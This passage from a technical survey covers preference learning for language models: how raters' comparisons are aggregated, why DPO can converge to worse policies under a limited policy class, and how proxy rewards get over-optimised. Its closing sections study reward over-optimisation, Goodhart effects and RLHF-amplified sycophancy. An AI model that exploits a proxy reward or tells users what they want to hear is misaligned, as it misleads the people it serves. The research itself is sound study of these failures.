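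How much average utility a method can lose depends on how consistent the raters are. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with consistency β. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study the worst-case ratio of the best available average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They prove that with one comparison per rater, this ratio is at least 1.08 for any method when β = 1 and at least 5 when β = 10. For large β, the ratio for the answer with the highest Bradley-Terry reward can be about twice the best method's, or possibly larger. The best method by this measure is Nash learning from human feedback, which fits no reward. It looks for a way of answering, possibly random, that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time.

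Repeated questions can supply the missing information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) considers ranking language models by average utility when β is known. The number of repeated comparisons needed per user and task grows like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models, and no method can do better. The obvious method, estimating each user's utility difference by maximum likelihood within the allowed range and then averaging, needs about 1/Δ² repetitions because cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them.

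One of their better methods uses harmonic numbers, H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If a model wins W of a rater's d comparisons, the method estimates the utility difference as (H(W) − H(d − W))/β, and the bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the average estimate is −0.15 with one comparison per rater, −0.31 with five and −0.34 with ten. Repeating comparisons doesn't help when raters never make errors, since they give the same answer every time, and it is rare in practice. Aiyer and Shao note that an early data set from LM Arena, a website where users compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

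Response times may help when each rater answers only once. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a model from psychology in which evidence drifts randomly until it reaches one of two boundaries. A stronger preference makes the drift faster and the decision quicker. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model. They derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted choices average to the mean utility difference. They prove that this estimate converges to the mean utility difference even if the boundary is unknown, as long as all raters share the same boundary.

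In their simulations, the error of the Bradley-Terry fit stopped falling as the data grew, while the error of the new method kept falling. They also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The cosine similarity between the estimated and target preferences, where 1 means the same direction, levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry and reached 0.998 with response times. This gain is small, and the method would be harder to apply to chatbot answers than to this simple task, because much of the response time goes into reading the answers and standard preference data sets don't record response times.

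The fitted reward can also be wrong when all raters have the same reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters whose attention varies between pairs. Their choices depend only on attention multiplied by the reward difference, so a large difference that raters barely notice can produce the same choices as a small one they examine carefully.

### Which aggregate is right

So far average utility has served as the true parameter, but many people would reject it as the target. It requires comparing one person's units with another's. If utilities express only each person's order of preference, then "0.1 units" and "1 unit" have no common meaning, and the average of −0.34 is meaningless. Echenique and colleagues want the average and accept that it needs a measure of intensity that is comparable between people. They use response time, which assumes that two people who decide equally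 fast have equally strong preferences.

Even if people's utilities were comparable, that would not determine which answer is best. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The average utilities are equal, but Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first. In the three-answer example above, each answer comes first under some reasonable rule.

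| Rule | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Highest average utility | a |
| Most majority contests won | a |
| Highest Borda count | b |
| Highest Nash welfare | b |
| Highest utility for the worst-off person | c |

Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Supporters see this as consensus, and critics say it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. People can also manipulate Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like a best falsely claimed to prefer c to b, then b's count would fall from 0.65 to 0.35 and a would win. People could similarly manipulate a method that averaged stated utilities by exaggerating theirs.

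The Bradley-Terry fit therefore has the wrong target for a developer who wants average utility, and the right one for a developer who wants the Borda order and compares all pairs equally often. Many developers have chosen neither. Some unintentionally change the rule by replacing the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which would put answer a first instead of b. It is harder to defend a ranking that changes with the number of paraphrases in the data or with how often each pair comes up, because those depend on how the developer collected the comparisons and not on what anyone prefers.

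## Direct Preference Optimization with a limited policy class

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on raters' comparisons of answers, without fitting a separate reward model. Even with unlimited data from raters who all share one reward and choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, DPO can converge to a result where the best answer is less likely than before training. This can happen because the derivation of DPO assumes that the language model can represent any probability distribution over answers, which no real model can do.

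### From two stages to one

A language model is a policy π, which gives each possible answer y to a prompt a probability π(y). Once developers have a reward model, the second stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from a base policy π_ref and looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation is over answers from π, r is the reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on trade. The number β > 0 sets the penalty for moving away from the base policy. If π can be any distribution, the maximiser is

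π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rafael Rafailov and co-authors turned this equation around in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term with Z cancels. Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and developers can fit the policy directly by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on that reward. This replaces two stages with one round of supervised learning. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls DPO the de facto standard for training on a fixed set of comparisons.

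The 2023 paper describes the method as working "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". That holds if the policy can be any distribution. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the formula for π* comes from optimising over the whole policy space. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-answer pairs, so it can't set each answer's probability separately.

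### The closest reward the policy can express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out where DPO converges in that case. Let r⋆ be the true reward, let p_ab(r) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) be the chance that a beats b under reward r, and let n_ab be the number of comparisons between a and b. Their Proposition 1 states that the implicit reward at the minimiser of the population loss is the r that minimises

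Σ n_ab · KL(p_ab(r⋆)‖p_ab(r))

among all the implicit rewards that policies in the class can have. Each KL term compares two probabilities of a win. This is White's result on misspecified likelihoods, applied to choices.

If some policy in the class has r⋆ as its implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, the sum can reach zero and DPO finds the right policy regardless of the counts. Otherwise DPO must fit some pairs at the expense of others, and the counts determine which pairs it fits well. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the limit in this case is the policy that best fits the preferences, which need not be the one closest to the optimal policy.

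### Three answers and one parameter

Gopalan and co-authors illustrate this with one prompt and three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The base policy gives each answer a probability of 1/3, so its mean reward is 1. The policy class has a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)/(1 + e^θ + e^(−θ)).

Raising θ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely. To match the rewards, both answers would have to become more likely relative to answer 3, but no value of θ achieves that.

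The true parameter here is the θ that maximises J. For small θ the mean reward is about 1 − θ/3 and the divergence from the base policy is about θ²/3, so

J ≈ 1 − θ/3 − βθ²/3,

which is largest at βθ = −½. The approximation is good when β is large, because the penalty then keeps θ small. With s = βθ, the true value is s = −0.5, which makes answer 2 the most likely.

Under DPO, the implicit rewards of the three answers are s, −s and 0, plus a shared constant. The reward of answer 1 minus that of answer 2 is therefore 2s. This difference should be −1, which requires s = −0.5. Matching the reward difference between answers 1 and 3 requires s = 1, and matching the difference between answers 2 and 3 requires s = −2.

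Let w₁₂, w₁₃ and w₂₃ be the shares of comparisons that each pair receives. Raters choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability σ(−1) = 0.269, answer 1 over answer 3 with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and answer 3 over answer 2 with probability σ(−2) = 0.119. For one pair, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the fitted reward difference is the fitted probability minus the true one. By the chain rule,

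L′(s) = 2w₁₂(σ(2s) − 0.269) + w₁₃(σ(s) − 0.731) + w₂₃(σ(s) − 0.119).

The second derivative is 4w₁₂σ′(2s) + (w₁₃ + w₂₃)σ′(s), where σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For s between −2 and 2, it lies between 0.07 and 1 for any values of the shares. The loss is therefore strongly convex and smooth on this interval, which always contains the minimiser.

At the base policy, s = 0, the gradient is

L′(0) = 0.462w₁₂ − 0.231w₁₃ + 0.381w₂₃.

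When the three pairs are equally common, this gradient is 0.204, so gradient descent correctly lowers s and converges to −0.43. If the pair of answers 1 and 3 makes up more than 64.6% of comparisons and the other two pairs are equally common, the gradient is negative and DPO moves s in the wrong direction from the first step.

| Share of comparisons between answers 1 and 3 | Limit of s | Most likely answer | Mean reward at β = 10 |
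|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.43 | 2 | 1.014 |
| 64.6% | 0 | All equal | 1.000 |
| 83% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.987 |
| 95% | 0.78 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Nearly 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.968 |

For comparison, s = −0.5 gives a mean reward of 1.017. The losses look small because β = 10 keeps every policy close to the base. Gopalan and colleagues use counts of 5, 5 and 50, which correspond to the 83% row, and report a mean reward of 0.895. Their θ of 0.40 implies β = 1.

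Maximising J with the true reward could never lower the mean reward below the base policy's. The base policy has no penalty, so any policy with a higher J must have a mean reward at least as high.

A held-out test with the same mix of comparisons would not reveal the failure. In the 83% case, the DPO policy agrees with the raters on 64% of test comparisons. The policy with s = −0.5 agrees on 36%, because it makes answer 3 more likely than answer 1 and most test comparisons are between those two answers.

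The loss in this example is convex because the policy's log-probabilities are linear in θ apart from a normalising term that cancels, so DPO reduces to logistic regression. With a neural network policy, the same loss is not convex in the weights. Proposition 1 still describes the global minimiser, but gradient descent might not reach it.

### Which comparisons should count

For large β, the best s in the example is half the reward of answer 1 minus half the reward of answer 2. The reward of answer 3 doesn't affect the best s, because the probability of answer 3 hardly changes with θ. But comparisons with answer 3 still affect the s that DPO finds, because DPO fits the same s to all the comparisons.

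Equal counts came close to the right answer because fitting the three reward differences by least squares, with equal weights, gives exactly −0.5. In general, when β is large and the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, as here, maximising J is equivalent to a least-squares fit of reward differences over pairs drawn independently from the base policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of this for any β, with pairs drawn from the policy in training. DPO uses the logistic loss instead of squared error and weights each pair by its count in the data set.

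Equal counts are therefore not right in general. Suppose the base policy has θ = 2 instead of 0, so it gives answer 1 with probability 0.867, answer 2 with probability 0.016 and answer 3 with probability 0.117. Let s be β times the change in θ. Answer 2 is so rare that raising θ mostly moves probability from answer 3 to answer 1, which is an improvement. For large β, the best s is +0.44, but DPO with equal counts still converges to −0.43. At β = 1 this lowers the mean reward from 0.899 to 0.869. If the pairs come from the base policy, 87% of comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, and DPO converges to +0.43, almost exactly the best value.

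So the same uneven mix of pairs that makes DPO fail under a uniform base policy is nearly ideal under this one. In the original example, pairs sampled from the base policy would be equally common, so the reversal occurs only if the comparisons come from another source. This is realistic, since developers often train new models on existing data sets of other models' answers.

### When two stages do better, and when they do worse

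Two-stage training avoids the reversal because the reward model can be more flexible than the policy. In the example, a reward model with a separate value for each answer recovers the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from any mix of comparisons that links the answers, and the second stage then finds the best θ. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods under unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each by J with the true reward.

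| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | Two stages at least as good | Either can win |

Their example for the lower left cell uses the same kind of policy class and a uniform base, but with rewards r, r and 0. By symmetry, DPO leaves the policy uniform for any r and β. The uniform policy is the best in the class when β is at least r/3. For smaller β, the best policy moves towards one of the two good answers. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy gives answer 3 less than 0.01% of the time and has a mean reward of nearly 1, while DPO's policy has a mean reward of 0.667. Gopalan and co-authors object that this example relies on a symmetric reward and that DPO leaves the policy unchanged in it, whereas in their own example DPO makes the policy worse.

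For the upper right cell, Shi and colleagues reverse the restriction. The policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must assign answer 3 the average of the other two answers' rewards. Fitting this model to the same preferences gives a constant reward, so the second stage leaves the policy uniform, but DPO finds the optimal policy. If the policy class and the reward class express the same rewards, DPO and the two-stage method give the same policy, which can be wrong.

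An online version of DPO collects new comparisons on the current policy's answers. Shi and colleagues prove that it can beat both standard DPO and two-stage training when the reward and policy classes match, but that it can still do worse than two-stage training when only the policy class is limited.

The experiments tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using safety prompts and an existing reward model as the true reward. Freezing the first half of the policy's layers limited the policy, and training only the reward model's last block and output layer limited the reward model. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was limited. The models are small and each condition had three runs, but the true reward was known, so the comparison measures the quantity in the theory.

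It is less clear which restriction is more common in practice. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its probability for the first token has to reflect the rewards of everything it might write afterwards. A reward model only has to score the finished answer. They construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on k of d features but the policy's first step depends on all of them. With n comparisons, the error of DPO's implicit reward is of order d/n, even though the policy class contains the best policy. A reward model that searches over all sets of k features reduces this to about k·log(d)/n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, that is 69/n, compared with 1,000/n for DPO, ignoring constants. However, the search requires a lot of computation. They also analyse a method that requires less, but its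 proven rate is √(k·log(d)/n), which is no better than DPO's at the sample sizes where their lower bound for DPO applies.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that can occur without a limited policy class. If the base policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough, DPO can minimise its loss and still leave that answer more likely than the preferred one. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, this happens once the base policy favours the rejected answer by a factor of about 2.7. But π*, the unrestricted maximiser of J, also favours the rejected answer in that case, so the failure comes from the penalty in J, and two-stage training with the same penalty would have the same result.

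### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that gives each answer an extra offset δ, which DPO's implicit reward then includes. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the comparisons by themselves and leave the policy untrained. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the best policy if someone added them to the true reward. For large β, this condition is

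Σ π_ref(y)·δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters, at the base policy.

In the three-answer example with a uniform base, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires answers 1 and 2 to have the same offset, u. We can set answer 3's offset to zero. The fitted rewards are then s + u, −s + u and 0. Setting s = −0.5 and u = 1.5 gives 1, 2 and 0, which are the true rewards. Because the model can now match the true rewards, the comparison counts no longer affect the fit, as long as the comparisons link all three answers. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for large enough β, the minimum of AuxDPO's population loss is arbitrarily close to the best policy in the class.

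In the simulation, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.50 both with counts of 5, 5 and 50 and with equal counts. The mean reward rises to 1.20, compared with 0.895 and 1.17 for DPO. The DPO results imply β = 1, where the large-β formula is inaccurate and the true best θ is about −1.0, with a mean reward of 1.42. AuxDPO thus removes the dependence on the counts but moves the policy only about half as far as it should.

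The condition is also hard to apply to a large model. In the theory, there are more possible answers than parameters, so non-zero offsets can satisfy the condition. In training, the offsets cover only the answers in the data, and the largest model tested has eight billion parameters. The gradients for a batch of a few answers are then very likely to be linearly independent, and if they are, only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly. The implementation for large models penalises violations of the condition instead of ruling them out, and adds a small term that pushes the offsets away from zero. It therefore computes something noticeably different from what the theorem covers.

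*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) develops another DPO-like algorithm and identifies how to handle general policy classes as its most important open question.

### What the benchmarks show

Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants on three open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (Llama3.1-8B, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B). One variant, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. The other, DPOP, adds a penalty that keeps the preferred answer likely. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions with ten options each, and RewardBench v2, which has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They trained either on part of the test benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a large public set of comparisons.

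The table gives the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama3.1-8B answered correctly. Before this training, the figure was 25.37%.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO did worse than the base model in five of the ten subjects listed, including history (32.55% against 38.06%) and law (23.61% against 27.25%). AuxDPO beat the base model in all ten.

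Another set of results gives the percentage change from the base model in how often each model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The largest gap was for Llama3.2-1B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench v2, where AuxDPO gained 43.27% and DPO gained 14.11%. However, IPO beat AuxDPO when the same model, also trained on UltraFeedback, was tested on MMLU-Pro, with a gain of 14.58% against AuxDPO's 12.52%.

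These are large improvements, but they don't establish that DPO's limited policy class was the problem. IPO and DPOP fail in the three-answer example in the same way as DPO, yet on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training, DPOP's gain over DPO was nearly half of AuxDPO's. Something other than misspecification must account for that part. AuxDPO's offsets might also help by absorbing noisy labels, so that the policy doesn't have to fit them. The experiments also have no two-stage baseline, although AuxDPO is meant to reach the two-stage solution. The measure is awkward too, since the best policy in the three-answer example agreed with fewer held-out comparisons than the failed one did.

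Some of the evidence does favour the AuxDPO paper's explanation. As the theory predicts, AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO when only a small part of the network was trained, which limits the policy class further. Weakening the penalty on the offsets by a factor of 100 cut AuxDPO's gain for Llama3.2-1B, trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, from 45.83% to 39.27%, about the same as DPO's 39.58%. So the advantage depended on the condition placed on the extra variables, not only on having them. A more direct test would use a known reward, as Shi and colleagues did, and measure how close AuxDPO comes to the best policy in the class.

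### Preferences that a larger model cannot fit

Enlarging the policy class brings DPO closer to the right policy only if some reward explains the preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the two problems. Let f(a, b) be the logarithm of the odds that a beats b. The rule that odds multiply in a Bradley-Terry model then becomes, for any three answers,

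f(a, b) + f(b, c) + f(c, a) = 0.

Wills and colleagues call the left side the curl and average its square over random triples of answers. This average is zero if and only if a Bradley-Terry model holds.

For the rewards 1, 2 and 0, the three log-odds around the triangle are −1, 2 and −1, which sum to zero, so DPO fails in this example only because of the policy class. A policy with two free parameters would remove the failure. In the previous section's example of three groups who disagreed, this sum, the curl, is ln 9, or about 2.2, so no policy's implicit reward can fit those preferences.

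Wills and colleagues show that the excess loss of the best achievable fit is at most the sum of two terms, one for the limited policy class and one for the curl. For a standard type of neural network, the class term shrinks towards zero as the network grows, while the curl term stays the same. They also show that if the log-odds and the fitted rewards are bounded, the excess loss is at least a constant multiple of the average squared curl, so a larger network can't remove this loss. AuxDPO can't remove it either, because each of its offsets applies to a single answer, so the offsets cancel around any triangle just as rewards do.

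## Proxy rewards that are maximised too far

Most of the calculations so far have been about where training ends. The path there also matters, because a user can stop training at any point. A proxy objective is a quantity that someone optimises in place of the one they want, such as a fitted reward in place of people's opinion of an answer. Optimising it often improves the wanted quantity at first and harms it later, as when the waiting-time fit passed the median on its way to the mean.

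### Two targets in the plane

Suppose a user wants the point a = (1, 0) but minimises half the squared distance to b = (2, 1). Gradient descent from (0, 0) with step size 0.1 moves in a straight line towards b. After t steps it has covered a fraction s = 1 − 0.9ᵗ of the way, and its squared distance to a is 5s² − 4s + 1.

| Step | Fraction of the way | Distance to b | Distance to a |
|---|---|---|---|
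| 0 | 0 | 2.236 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 1.320 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.780 | 0.718 |
| 16 | 0.815 | 0.414 | 1.029 |
| 30 | 0.958 | 0.095 | 1.325 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1.414 |

The distance to a is smallest at s = 0.4, where it is 0.447. From step 16 on, the iterate is further from a than it was before training.

For a general start x₀, the turning point is where the perpendicular from a meets the line from x₀ to b:

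s* = (a − x₀)·(b − x₀)/‖b − x₀‖².

The squared distance to a is a parabola in s centred on s*, so this one number determines what happens.

| s* | Effect of minimising the proxy |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | Every step hurts |
| Between 0 and ½ | Helps at first, ends worse than the start |
| Between ½ and 1 | Helps at first, then gives back part of the gain |
| 1 or more | Every step helps |

A ridge penalty has the same effect here as stopping early. Adding (λ/2)‖x‖² to the loss moves the minimiser to b/(1 + λ), which is on the same line. With λ = 1.5, the minimiser is at s = 0.4. Choosing λ = 1.5 or stopping at step 5 requires knowing roughly where a is.

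For other losses, let T be the loss the user cares about and P the proxy loss. A small gradient step on P changes T by about −γ∇T·∇P, so the first steps help if the two gradients make an angle of less than 90° at the start. If T is strongly convex and smooth with constants m and L, then minimising P completely is sure to beat doing nothing when

‖b − a‖ < √(m/L)·‖x₀ − a‖,

where a and b are now the minimisers of T and P. This holds because T exceeds its minimum by at most (L/2)‖b − a‖² at b and by at least (m/2)‖x₀ − a‖² at x₀.

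The wanted quantity can also change direction more than once. Suppose the wanted parameter is a = (1, 1) and the proxy loss is ½(x − 2)² + 0.005(y − 1)², which is strongly convex but much flatter in y and has its minimum at b = (2, 1). When gradient descent starts from (0, 0) with step size 0.1, the distance to a falls from 1.414 to 0.994 at step 7, rises to 1.373 around step 52 and then slowly falls towards 1. Someone who saw the distance rising at step 20 could not tell from that alone that it would fall again.

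### Rewards with a Kullback–Leibler penalty

The penalised objective from the previous section is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is now a proxy reward. The expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so it has no curvature. The divergence is the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers, and its second derivative with respect to π(y) is 1/π(y), which is at least 1. Minus J is therefore strongly convex in the probabilities with m = β. It is not smooth, because 1/π(y) has no upper limit as π(y) approaches zero.

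The previous section gave the maximiser, π*(y) = π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z, without proof. Substituting log π_ref = log π* − r/β + log Z into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The divergence is zero at π = π* and positive everywhere else, so π* is the only maximiser.

Write t = 1/β for the optimisation pressure and π_t for the optimal policy at that pressure. The logarithm of π_t(y) changes with t at the rate r(y) − E_t[r], where E_t is the average under π_t. For a true reward u, multiplying by π_t(y)u(y) and summing over answers gives

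d/dt E_t[u] = E_t[u·(r − E_t[r])] = Cov_t(u, r).

The true reward therefore rises with pressure as long as it covaries positively with the proxy under the current policy. Setting u = r turns the covariance into a variance, so the mean proxy reward never falls.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the total change from the base policy exactly, as Cov₀(u, e^(tr))/Z. The paper applies this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false belief. If a policy agrees with probability p, then p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) times the difference in mean proxy reward between agreeing and correcting answers. Rare agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of this change at high pressure. In the paper's experiments, differences in mean reward between the two kinds of answer were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration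 tested.

The covariance also gives a condition for safe optimisation. Let h(r) be the average true reward among answers with proxy reward r. Pressure only reweights answers by their proxy reward, so it leaves h unchanged. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses the fact that Cov_t(u, r) = Cov_t(h(r), r). If h never decreases, this covariance is never negative, so no amount of pressure lowers the true reward. Pressure can do harm only if higher-scoring answers are worse on average over some range of proxy rewards.

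### Three answers, one of them rare

Suppose the base policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3. The proxy matches the true reward for the two common answers but overestimates it by 6 for the rare one.

| 1/β | Chance of the third answer | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
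| 0 | 1.0% | 0.525 | 0.465 | 0.161 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.701 | 0.503 | −0.048 |
| 1 | 9.8% | 0.954 | 0.364 | −0.574 |
| 2 | 49.3% | 1.925 | −1.032 | −2.002 |

The true reward peaks at 0.505 when 1/β is about 0.42, drops below its starting value when 1/β reaches about 0.75, and tends to −3 as 1/β grows. At the start, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.48. A test on 100 answers from the base policy has a 37% chance of not including the third answer, and the two rewards agree perfectly on such a test.

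Best-of-N selection optimises the proxy without any training, by drawing N answers from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. In this example, the mean true reward rises to 0.78 at N = 4, is below 0.465 again from N = 15 onwards, and reaches −1.54 at N = 100. The peak is much higher than under the KL penalty because best-of-N uses only the order of the proxy rewards. The penalised optimum also depends on their size, so the third answer's score of 3 raises its probability from the beginning.

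A small average error in the proxy does not rule out harm. The mean absolute error under the base policy is 0.06. If the third answer had a probability of one in a million, the error would be only 0.000006. The mean true reward would then rise to 0.96 and turn negative only when 1/β passed about 6, but its limit would still be −3. A low enough error makes the proxy safe for a fixed penalty, but a weak enough penalty can make the proxy harmful for any fixed positive error, however small.

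In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and co-authors prove that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward, on a given data distribution, guarantees low regret, which is the shortfall in true reward from the best policy. They also prove that for any fixed error level, some data distributions allow high regret. They show that similar problems remain when the policy is regularised.

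### Goodhart's law and extreme errors

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat this as a question about probability distributions. In their model, a measure equals the goal plus an independent error, and someone keeps only the candidates with the highest measure. Stricter selection stops improving the goal under the weak form of Goodhart's law, and makes it worse under the strong form.

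How the average goal changes as the measure rises depends on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and error are both normal, the average goal keeps rising. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, which produces extreme values much more often, the average goal rises and then falls back towards ½, its value without selection. This happens because a candidate with an enormous measure must have an enormous error, and the error needed is about as likely when the goal is low as when it is high.

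For that power-law case, they suggest as a rule of thumb that the selected fraction should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between goal and measure. At ρ = 0.9, the minimum is 48% of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the error may depend on the goal, they construct a case where stricter selection drives the average goal to minus infinity, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to dependent errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares several settings and reports that selection remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and that the outcome worsens as the error's tail becomes heavier.

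A KL penalty does not protect against very heavy tails in the proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. Suppose the proxy's error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ under the base policy. A new policy that produces errors above one million in one of every 100,000 answers raises the mean proxy reward by about 15, at a divergence of only 0.0003. Almost all its answers are the same as before, so the true reward hardly changes. If the error were standard normal, raising its mean by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

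If the tails are heavy, Z is infinite, so J has no maximum even though it is strongly concave. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so a maximum exists, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it.

Under the KL penalty, errors that are independent of the true reward and not heavy-tailed do not lower the true reward. If r = u + x with x independent of u, then e^(tr) splits into a factor for each, so u and x remain independent at every pressure. The covariance of u and r is then Var_t(u), which is never negative. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors and an unbounded true reward, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

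They also looked at the scores from two open reward models. The results were consistent with light tails, though one plot was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that raised the reward enough to justify the divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.35. They conclude that the declines in earlier experiments probably come from errors that depend on the true reward, as in the three-answer example.

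### A 2022 experiment with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known of those experiments. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

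The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers, unrelated to the KL penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero when d is twice its peak value for best-of-N and e ≈ 2.7 times for reinforcement learning, or at 4 and 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed its prediction up to N = 60,000.

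With larger proxies and more comparisons, the gold score peaked higher and declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy, equal to the gold score's share of the proxy's variance. Because the expected gold score would never fall under this model, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

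Adding an explicit KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL in their runs. It acted like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on training settings. In the convex calculation, too, changing β only selects a different point on the same curve of policies.

The gold model is only a stand-in for people. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Disagreement between raters, among other things, can cause this second gap.

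### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

The true reward can also rise and then fall without a separately trained reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4's judgements serving as the true reward. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the results are not specific evidence for the logarithmic form.

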